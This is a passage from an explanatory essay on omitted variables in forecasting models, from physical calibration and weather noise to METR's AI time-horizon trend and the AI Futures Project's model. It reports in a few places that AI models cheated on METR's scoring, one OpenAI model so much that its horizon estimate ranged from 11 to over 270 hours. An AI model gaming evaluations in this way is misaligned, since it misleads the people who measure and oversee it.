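Here x is the input, η is the model with its unknown parameters θ, and ε is measurement error. The discrepancy term δ(x) is the systematic difference between the best version of the model and reality. Kennedy and O'Hagan gave δ a Gaussian process prior, which treats it as an unknown smooth curve. Before seeing the data, the scientist expects δ to be zero on average and to have similar values at neighbouring inputs.

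Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, tested this on an imaginary "simple machine". The machine turns effort x into work, and some of the work is lost to friction:

work = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

The scientist's model leaves out friction and sets work equal to θx, where x is effort. The true value of θ is 0.65, the work that each unit of effort would produce without friction. Effort ranges from 0.2 to 4, and at an effort of 4 the machine produces 2.17 instead of the 2.6 it would produce without friction.

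Suppose the scientist takes 11 evenly spaced measurements, each with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.01, and fits the model without a discrepancy term. The estimate of θ is about 0.563, with a standard error of about 0.001. The true value is 70 standard errors away, and more measurements would not correct this. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) calculates a best-fitting θ of 0.5658 over the whole range.

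Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan found that adding a discrepancy term δ with a vague prior made predictions correct within the range of the data, but the estimate of θ still missed the true value. This happens because δ can make up for any error in θ. At an effort of 4, a θ of 0.65 with a discrepancy of −0.43 gives the same work as a θ of 0.563 with a discrepancy of −0.09. The data cannot separate the two, and a prior centred on zero gives more weight to the smaller discrepancy. Pratt and Schlaifer found the same ambiguity in regressions with omitted variables.

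The wrong θ matters if the engineer wants to change the machine. If perfect lubrication removed all the friction, work at an effort of 4 would rise from 2.17 to 2.6, a gain of 0.43. Someone who believes that θ is 0.563 would expect it to rise only to 2.25, a gain of 0.08, and may decide that lubrication is not worth the money.

To recover θ, the scientist has to know something about the missing cause. Friction takes away nothing when effort is zero and more as effort increases, so δ should start at zero and slope downwards. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan recovered the true value only with realistic prior information of this kind. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) concludes that the only way to reduce the bias is to know the form of the discrepancy beforehand.

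*Physical Parameter Calibration* tries to use less information than Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan. It treats their information about the slope of δ as hard to obtain and instead restricts the total discrepancy over some range of effort. Without measurement error, requiring the total to be zero over the full range would give a θ of 0.574. Requiring it to be zero only for efforts from 0.2 to 1, where friction is slight, would give 0.628. A third version sets the total to its true value, −0.6035, and gives 0.65, but nobody would know that value in practice. The second version is the most instructive, since an engineer could well know that friction hardly matters at low effort.

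Whether a vague prior is good enough depends on the purpose. *A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models* (2026) recommends a discrepancy function whose shape the modeller does not restrict in advance. That is sensible for predicting work at an effort of 3 from measurements at 2.9 and 3.2. Far outside the data, however, a discrepancy with a zero-mean prior returns to zero, so the forecast reverts to that of the model without friction.

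### Random terms in weather and climate models

Meteorologists know the equations for most of what their models omit, but no computer can solve them for every cloud. In *Stochastic Climate Models* (1976), Klaus Hasselmann, a German climate scientist, showed how noise could replace the missing detail. Because weather changes within days and the temperature of the upper ocean changes over months, he treated the weather as a series of random disturbances to a slowly changing system.

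Suppose the sea surface keeps 99 per cent of any temperature anomaly from one day to the next, and each day's weather adds an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. The anomaly then has a standard deviation of 0.7 °C, and its correlation with its value 30 days later is 0.74. Independent daily disturbances add up to slow swings in ocean temperature, just as random lottery digits produced slow swings in Slutzky's sums. Hasselmann could use independent noise because today's weather has little connection with the weather a few weeks later, and a few weeks is a short time for the ocean.

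This separation fails inside a weather forecast. The model divides the atmosphere into boxes several kilometres wide and uses a formula to estimate the average effect of the clouds in each box from its temperature and humidity. The actual clouds differ from this average, and they often belong to storm systems that cover many boxes and last for hours. If the model added an independent random term to each box, the terms would nearly cancel out over a large area, as independent differences between households do in a whole market. An error shared by a whole storm system would not cancel out. Independent terms at successive time steps would also nearly cancel out, so the noise has to be correlated in both space and time to affect the forecast as real errors do.

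The random disturbance also has to depend on the state of the model, because the formula's error can be large in a thunderstorm but is small in a clear, dry sky. Glenn Shutts and Tim Palmer confirmed this in 2007 with a simulation detailed enough to represent individual storm clouds, in which the heating varied more where its average was larger. Modellers therefore often multiply the calculated effect by a random factor. If the formula produces no storm, however, this method can't add one, because the effect being multiplied is zero.

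The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) introduced such a scheme in 1998, with factors between 0.5 and 1.5. A later version combined random patterns of three sizes, from 500 kilometres and six hours to 2,000 kilometres and 30 days. The Centre runs many forecasts from slightly different starting points, and the spread between them should match the typical error, but without random terms it was too small. Roberto Buizza, Martin Miller and Palmer reported in 1999 that the scheme increased the spread and improved the forecast probabilities of rain. Random numbers contain no information about which storms will form, so the main gain to expect is better probabilities.

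A simplified model of the atmosphere devised by Edward Lorenz allows a more controlled test, because researchers can know its true behaviour exactly. It has slow variables for the large-scale weather and fast ones for small-scale processes. Hannah Arnold, Irene Moroz and Palmer, in *Stochastic Parametrizations and Model Uncertainty in the Lorenz '96 System* (2013), forecast the slow variables with a model that replaced the fast ones with a formula. They started from the exact initial state, so the errors came only from this replacement. Adding noise to the formula improved the forecasts, and noise that persisted over time did significantly better than noise that was independent from one time step to the next.

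Modellers are moving away from designing noise by hand. In late 2024, ECMWF replaced its random factors with a scheme that varies individual parameters inside the formulas. In July 2025 it also began running a machine-learning ensemble, trained on past weather to turn random numbers into realistic differences between forecasts. ECMWF reported that the machine-learning ensemble was up to 20 per cent more accurate than the physics-based one on some measures.

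Ferran Alet and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further in *Skillful Joint Probabilistic Weather Forecasting from Marginals* (2025). At each step, their network applies one set of 32 random numbers to the whole globe, and the effect of these numbers depends on the current weather. Although training scored the forecasts one location at a time, the network learned realistic spatial patterns. It outperformed the leading earlier machine-learning ensemble. These systems replace the whole forecasting model, so their better scores do not measure the value of the noise alone.

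The errors of a cloud formula are likely to keep much the same distribution in similar weather, because clouds will follow the same physics next year. Economists have no comparable assurance that foreign customers will keep ordering as they did.

### Preparing for the worst disturbance

In *Robustness* (2008), Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapt robust control, an engineering technique, for people who have to act but do not trust any probability distribution for what their model omits. The decision-maker keeps one model as an approximation and imagines an opponent who adds the most harmful disturbance within a set bound. This disturbance may respond to past events, so it can represent omitted causes that persist or are related to the included ones. The decision-maker then chooses the action with the smallest loss in that worst case.

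Suppose a central bank forecasts inflation 3 points above its target. Each point added to the interest rate lowers inflation by 1 point, and the bank wants to minimise the squared inflation gap plus the squared change in the interest rate. If it trusts its model, it raises the rate by 1.5 and leaves a gap of 1.5. Now suppose that an unknown influence could move inflation by up to 1 point either way. The worst case is an extra point of inflation, and the bank best prepares for it by raising the rate by 2.

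| Unknown influence on inflation | Loss if the rate rises by 1.5 | Loss if the rate rises by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 8.5 | 8 |
| 0 | 4.5 | 5 |
| −1 | 2.5 | 4 |

The robust choice gives the bank a better result in the worst case but a worse one in the other two. Alexei Onatski and James Stock applied the method to a small model of the American economy in 2002. The robust policies usually reacted more strongly than the policy that would be best if the model were right. They also depended heavily on how Onatski and Stock described the uncertainty, so economists who use the method still have to think about what they have left out. Sims objected in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001) that someone who follows the rule acts as if they believed the worst case, and may not notice how implausible that belief is.

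The bound largely determines the answer. Hansen and Sargent suggest choosing it by how easily a statistician could tell the approximating model from the worst-case one with the available data. If the two are hard to tell apart, the decision-maker should take the worst case seriously. For the firm with 60 months of sales, the statistician would choose the wrong model 10 per cent of the time if the constant were wrong by 0.47. A bound set this way protects the firm against errors that would be hard to detect in its records. It would not cover a rise in average orders from 2 to 5 next month, and a firm that wants protection against a shift of that size has to choose a wider bound on other grounds.

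## Trend forecasts of AI capability and what they leave out

Many forecasts of AI capability have only one explanatory variable, the date. The best known extend a trend that METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, first published in March 2025. METR measures each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes with a given success rate, usually 50 per cent. A 50 per cent horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

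METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of the successful attempts, and uses estimates where it has no reliable times.
2. The AI model attempts each task six times, within a limit on time and on the amount of text it may process.
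3. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited the scoring instead of doing the task, and re-score them.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the point where this curve crosses 50 per cent.

### A regression on the date

The trend is a regression of the logarithm of the horizon on the release date:

log₂ H(t) = a + b·t + u(t)

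H(t) is the horizon of a model released at date t, and b is the number of doublings a year. The disturbance u is a model's distance from the line, in doublings, so a model with u = 1 has twice the horizon that the trend implies. Everything else that affects the horizon is an omitted influence, but u includes only part of it.

| Omitted influence | Where its effect goes |
|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | Mostly into b, because it has grown steadily over the same years |
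| Training methods | Into u for the models that use a new method, or into b if methods keep improving |
| Choice of tasks | Into a if it changes all horizons by the same factor, into b if it changes long ones more |
| Scoring rules | Into u for a model that cheats unusually often, into b if newer models cheat more |
| Limits on use, such as supporting software, text budgets and decisions not to release a model | Into u, or into a if the limits stay the same |

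The slope b is therefore like the firm's slope on advertising, which included the effect of the shops. It forecasts well as long as the omitted influences keep growing with the date as they have so far.

### The choice of starting year

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, had the longest horizon in the new table, at 320 minutes. The next table projects that figure one year ahead.

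| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Horizon after a year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 93 hours |

The highest forecast is almost five times the lowest, and after two years the ratio would be 23. The choice of tasks matters as well. With the old tasks' doubling time of 109 days, the 93 hours would be 54. (The starting point has since moved too, because in March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent.)

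METR gives a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, which excludes the long-run figure of 196 days. With the old tasks, the interval was 129 to 211 days, which included the long-run figure. But METR computes these intervals by resampling the tasks and the runs. They show how much the estimate might change with other tasks, but don't account for the chance that the few models in the sample happened to lie above or below the trend, which the equation represents with u.

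### Errors that the models share

If each model's u were an independent draw, a few models would be enough to distinguish the two trends. Suppose eight models come out at regular intervals over two years and u has a standard deviation of half a doubling. The standard error of b is then 0.27 doublings a year. The long-run trend is 1.9 doublings a year and the trend since 2024 is 4.1, so the gap between them is about eight standard errors.

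If the tasks that matter for the last four models make all four horizons look twice as long as they should, b rises by 0.67, or about two and a half standard errors. Evaluating more models on the same tasks would not remove this overestimate. It would have to be tenfold to produce the whole gap.

The change of tasks in January 2026 shows that errors of this kind occur. It lowered the horizons of two 2023 versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised that of GPT-5, released in 2025, by 55 per cent. The revisions varied with release date and made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Changing the supporting software had a smaller effect overall, though replacing METR's own system reduced GPT-4o's horizon on the old tasks from 9.2 minutes to 6.0.

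Each measurement depends on only a few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 that take one to four hours, the range that mattered most for the models of 2025. The topics of these tasks are public, so a company could train its models on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

When a model solves nearly all the long tasks, the data barely constrain the upper end of the curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein, who called the measurement "extremely noisy". In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

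Scoring became a larger problem the following month. METR put the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model had cheated. It called none of these figures robust. The highest is 4.6 doublings above the lowest, which is about 13 months of progress at the fast pace and two and a half years at the slow one. The differences come from METR's choice of counting rule, and the same choice will arise for later models if they cheat too. A forecaster who treats u as random noise would still have to take one of the three figures as the outcome.

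The doubling time is less sensitive than the horizons to uncertainty about how long tasks take people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis by a pseudonymous forum writer, allowed for this uncertainty. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

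Multiplying every horizon by 2.3 adds 1.2 to a and does not change b. Only an error that varies with task length can change b, and ErnestScribbler describes one that the available data cannot rule out. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the times for those tasks would be too short, and the latest models' horizons would be too low compared with those of earlier models.

### A change of regime

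Results from other tests can show whether the faster pace is specific to METR's tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into a Capabilities Index. It found that the best score on the index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. A later estimate, with data up to September 2026, put the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

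METR's measure and the index both began rising faster at about the same time. They are largely separate, since a mistake in METR's human times or scoring would not affect the index, so a change in the underlying trend is more likely than noise around a single trend. They are not fully independent, because they test many of the same models and rely mainly on tasks with answers that a computer can check. Both would therefore miss a lack of progress on other work.

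Measuring capability by task length may explain part of the speed-up in METR's trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through most of the easy stretch between 2023 and the end of 2024, so a trend that starts in 2024 probably includes some doublings that were easier to achieve. But horizons kept growing quickly afterwards, from 60 to 320 minutes in the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, a doubling every 113 days.

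A new training method could also have changed the pace for a time. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a 2026 forum post, links the faster growth to reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The post predicts that the slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. If a company raises this share from 1 to 50 per cent, RL gets fifty times as much compute from the same total, but any further increase in the share can at most double it. If this is right, the faster pace is real but temporary, which makes it a poor basis for a forecast several years ahead.

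In November 2026, METR reported a further speed-up at Anthropic, after eleven weeks with access to the company's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), progress on Anthropic's own index of test results had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of this to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, but warned that the earlier pace might have been unusually low. Outsiders cannot check the explanation because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful before the report was published.

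Forecasters can disagree about the shape of the curve. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump at the model Mythos, with the same pace before and after it. The unreleased models in METR's report do not fit that reading. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots the published points and finds that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits them well.

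A one-time jump in capability and a change in the trend's slope affect forecasts very differently. If capability jumps by one doubling, forecasts from the old line are too low by a factor of two until the forecaster moves the line up, which an intercept correction would do after one error. If the slope changes, each new model is further from the old line than the last, so a correction to the level is soon out of date. The forecaster can rarely tell which has happened from a handful of points soon after the change.

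### Benchmark tasks and real work

Every task in METR's original set has a clear goal and automatic scoring. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists what such tasks leave out, including work with other people, limited resources and mistakes that carry a heavy penalty, and concludes that the trend is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than paid work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though at very different levels.

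Internal company data allow a more direct comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. If success falls with the logarithm of task length, as in METR's curves, the 50 per cent horizon on this work was about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. METR's tests gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours in February. The horizon is therefore far shorter on real research, but its doubling time is about five months, which falls between METR's two estimates of doubling time.

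The trend looks worse at a higher success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data at 80 per cent success and finds much slower growth from June to October than an extension of METR's chart would give. The same rough curves also show slow growth, with the 80 per cent horizon rising from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, although those values lie far below the shortest tasks in the data. The mix of tasks may also have changed, and if researchers hand over harder work as the agents improve, success rates will rise more slowly than ability.

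METR has begun to include much longer and more open-ended tasks, and published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities still grow exponentially, but that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. A trend fitted to checkable tasks has no term for judgement, and forecasters cannot tell from its past errors where judgement will matter.

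### Compute as an explicit variable

Computing power is the easiest omitted driver to put into the equation, because companies buy it and outsiders can estimate how much they have. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the horizon as a function of training compute and algorithms, and let spending on compute also drive better algorithms. A simplified version of the argument runs:

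1. Let log horizon = α·(log compute) + β·(log quality of algorithms).
2. Compute grows at a rate g.
3. Researchers need compute for their experiments, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. In the long run, the quality of algorithms therefore grows at a rate k·g.
4. The log horizon then grows at (α + βk)·g, which is proportional to the growth of compute.

If the growth of compute halves, so does the growth of the horizon. This result depends on step 3. Compute and horizons both grew at roughly constant rates between 2019 and 2025, so the data show the horizon's total growth but not how much came from each source. An alternative model in which algorithms improve at their own pace, regardless of compute, would fit those years just as well. The table starts from 320 minutes and the 196-day trend, and assumes for the alternative model that compute directly accounts for half of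 past growth.

| Forecast when the growth of compute halves | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Simple trend, which ignores the change | 19 hours | 256 hours |
| Algorithms improve at their own pace | 14 hours | 97 hours |
| Algorithms depend on compute | 10 hours | 37 hours |

After one year, the choice between the two compute models matters less than the choice between 196 and 89 days. After three years, the simple trend gives a forecast almost seven times as high as the proportional model's. As with the COVID-19 models, the omitted cause matters most in long-range forecasts.

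METR is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the speed-up in progress at Anthropic, which counts against the assumption that progress is strictly proportional to compute growth. The model of Whitfill and colleagues deliberately excludes the possibility that software improvements alone could drive further software improvements. However, the speed-up at Anthropic does not show that progress would continue if compute were scarce.

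A forecaster using such a model must also forecast compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger investments take longer to complete. A company can rent up to $30 million worth of chips almost at once. A data centre costing $3 billion takes one to two years, one costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three, and a new chip factory, at $300 billion, takes four to five.

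Suppose a company increases its investment tenfold, waits for the hardware, trains for half a year and only then decides on the next increase. Its compute grows tenfold a year if the wait is six months, but only by a factor of 2.2 a year if the wait is two and a half years. Companies can avoid some of the delay by ordering earlier, but they then commit larger sums before they know whether the last increase paid off.

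Long lead times also make compute easier to forecast than most drivers of AI capability. A data centre that will open in two years is already under construction, so forecasters can use current construction to estimate future compute, but they have no similar evidence about the next training method.

### The record of simple trends

METR defends its exponential line because it fit the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR has seen no slowdown in the data, so although an S-shaped curve that levels off is plausible in the long run, tiny changes in the measurements would greatly change its estimated ceiling. A forecaster who uses the exponential line estimates only two parameters and does not have to forecast the drivers of progress.

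A good fit to old data is weak evidence, so the models released since March 2025 are a better test. When METR published the trend, it reported a doubling time of seven months and said that the pace might have risen to a doubling every four months in 2024. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, the seven-month trend implies about 160 minutes nine months later, and the four-month trend implies about 285. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The seven-month forecast was about half the measured value. The four-month forecast was close, although METR had suggested that pace on the basis of very few models.

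An argument from causes did worse over the same months. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalls finding the case for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. Such progress might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. Greenblatt was right about the cause but overestimated its effect. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 138 minutes on the tasks METR then used, where the seven-month trend implied about 100 minutes and the four-month pace about 145.

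In 2026 AI capability again grew faster than the long-term trend. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that in January the trend pointed to a time horizon of slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. A month later METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, while the long-term trend implied 7 and the pace since 2024 implied just under 10. The estimate's very wide interval includes all three figures. By May, METR had estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

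Those results support the faster pace for forecasts of a few months. They cannot show whether Cotra's forecast for December is right, because both 24 and 40 hours are longer than METR trusts its January tasks to measure. The longer tasks of November raise that limit, but changing the tasks in January cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, so a new set may change it again.

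## Causal models of AI progress and adjustments made by judgement

Some forecasters model the things that drive AI progress, such as computing power, researchers and the help that AI gives those researchers, instead of extending a trend. The best-known attempt comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group directed by Daniel Kokotajlo. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In December it replaced the forecasting model behind the scenario with a new one, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), and has revised it several times since.

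### How automated coding speeds up research

The model keeps track of "effective compute", which is the computing power that goes into training an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. In simplified form, the calculation repeats these steps:

1. Start from projections of a leading company's computing power and research staff.
2. Add the coding that AI agents do to the coding that people do. More capable AI does more of it.
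3. Work out how many experiments the company can run with this labour and its computing power. If computing power is scarce, extra coding helps less and less.
4. Multiply by "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. AI improves this as well.
5. Convert the resulting research effort into better software, allowing for the fact that each improvement is harder to find than the last.
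6. Combine the better software with the growth in training compute to get a more capable AI, and return to step 2.

The main milestones are an automated coder, which could replace the company's whole coding staff, and a superhuman AI researcher, which would make its human researchers obsolete as well. "Top-expert-dominating AI" comes after these and is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

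Step 5 largely determines how much the feedback speeds up progress. Suppose that software efficiency normally triples every year, that research effort has to triple every year to keep this up, and that AI then permanently doubles the effort. If improvements did not get harder to find, efficiency would grow ninefold a year, and after two years it would be nine times as high as without AI. If the effort needed for each percentage gain rises in proportion to efficiency, efficiency is only 1.7 times as high as without AI after one year and 1.9 times as high after two, and the ratio never exceeds 2. The first assumption was implicit in the model behind *AI 2027*. Its developers had not noticed this, and they corrected it in December.

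After full automation, progress depends on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. With the old model's median parameters, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new model's median case, each takes 1.2 times as long if only research taste improves. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take 17 months in the old model and 45 in the new one. But the doublings still get faster in 38 per cent of the new model's simulations. The ratio depends on how much better the best researchers are than typical ones, how quickly AI acquires taste and how fast ideas become harder to find. There is little direct evidence on any of these.

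### Measured and guessed parameters

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its model's parameters are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The December version predicted when the automated coder would arrive by extending METR's measured trend in time horizons to the length such a coder would need, which nobody has measured. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of that length from three years to one, at an 80 per cent success rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the predicted date forward by about six months.

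The shape of the curve matters more. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 parameters, an exponential trend put the arrival of an automated coder in 2034, five years later than a curve in which each doubling is faster than the last.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described both problems as huge weaknesses and added two other ways to forecast when the automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates the growth of AI companies' revenue, and the other, which they prefer, extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from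 August 2026. The table shows the effect of changing one of his estimates at a time.

| Estimate changed | Date of the automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, the low end of a METR study | Spring 2030 |
| Present uplift of 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, from Anthropic's surveys | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 for an automated coder | September 2028 |

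The present uplift makes the most difference and is the easiest of the three to measure, but the evidence on its growth is poor so far. Surveys at Anthropic show uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean.

The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the parameters for all three. The AI Futures Project concedes that its authors may have been biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results before choosing. The revenue method also includes a large guess about growth. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the authors assumed growth of five to seven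 times a year because they expected a slowdown.

### Whether guessed mechanisms add information

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who had read the code of the earlier *AI 2027* model published a long critique of it. One target was the assumption, to which the model gave about 40 per cent of the weight, that time horizons would first double in 4.5 months and that each later doubling would take 10 per cent less time. The total time for all future doublings is then

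4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or at a billionth of a second. The 10 per cent greatly affected the forecast, yet the model included no uncertainty about it. The critic also fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted the past about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

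The feedback from AI to research had a similar problem. The critic ran the model's equation backwards and found it implied that AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, but one of the model's forecasters had estimated that AI tools sped up research by only 3 to 30 per cent. A second version of the model appeared to start from a curve fitted to test scores, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. The critic concluded that the model had far too many parameters for so little data, and that forecasters' expectations can easily determine the result of such a model.

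Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, checked the critique for factual errors before it was published. He disagreed about method but accepted some of the criticism. He agreed to drop one of the arguments for ever-faster doublings, and his updated model allowed for uncertainty about the 10 per cent. He also confirmed that a widely shared graph of the forecast had not come from the model. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that his median forecast for top-expert-dominating AI moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July, partly because of corrections to the model.

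Rebuilding the model in December changed the forecast much more. With Lifland's median parameters, the date of a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger version of the automated coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. New parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizons, accounted for about one of the five years. Two came from a smaller estimated effect of AI on research before that milestone. This effect had been overstated in the earlier model, partly because it left out diminishing returns and partly because of a programming error. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added another year, and including the computing power needed for experiments added one more.

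Lifland and his colleagues defend such models because they make a forecaster's reasoning explicit, so others can replace the guesses they reject. The correction for diminishing returns supports this defence, since it needed no new measurements and anyone who had kept the same beliefs in their head might never have noticed the mistake. But the history also supports the critic. If changes to a model's equations can move its median by several years with little new evidence, a date from that model is not precise to within a year or two. A causal model can show what a set of guesses implies and which of them would be most worth measuring, but it cannot make the guesses more accurate.

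### Adjusting the model's output

Like central bankers, the AI Futures Project's forecasters adjust the model's output for what they think it omits before publishing their final view, which they call an "all-things-considered" forecast. The dates in the table are medians, meaning the forecaster gives each milestone an even chance of being reached by its date.

| When | Forecaster and milestone | Model's output | Adjusted forecast |
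|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland, superhuman coder | 2027 and 2028, from two versions | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Lifland, automated coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo, automated coder | Late 2029 | Late 2029, with a wider spread |
| January 2026 | Lifland, top-expert-dominating AI | About mid-2036 | January 2035 |
| August 2026 | Halstead, automated coder by January 2030 | 70% | 60% |
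| August 2026 | Halstead, automated coder by January 2035 | Nearly 90% | 80% |

Lifland set a later date for the automated coder than the model did, mainly because of mistakes he had not yet found and because the model has no separate variable for training data, which may run short. He set an earlier date for top-expert-dominating AI because the model also omits the use of AI to design and build computer hardware and to automate the wider economy. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened its distribution, giving more weight both to large changes within a year and to delays of decades.

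Brendan Halstead, the third author, also adjusted individual simulations. He capped the time between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI at two, five or ten years in three-quarters of his simulations, to allow for faster hardware production. He set a minimum of six months in a quarter of them, to allow for steps that cannot be hurried. These adjustments resemble a discrepancy term whose form comes from the modeller's knowledge of what the model omits, though Halstead had to guess all the numbers.

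Adjustments for unknown mistakes are harder to justify, because nobody knows whether those mistakes make the forecast too early or too late. In August 2026 Lifland was glad that he had moved his forecast for the superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030, since the later date seemed more accurate. By November he and his colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more advanced milestone, in 2027. If they are right, the adjustment made the forecast he published in 2025 worse.

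### A surprise within three months

That change of mind followed METR's November report on the speed-up at Anthropic. METR estimated that the speed-up was about twofold, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an effect at least that large by November had been below 4 per cent even in the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's.

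This counts against the model, though how much depends on METR's estimate. On a logarithmic scale, 80 per cent of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.7. At the bottom of METR's range, the same calculation gives 1.3^0.8, or 1.2. That would be no great surprise, since Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

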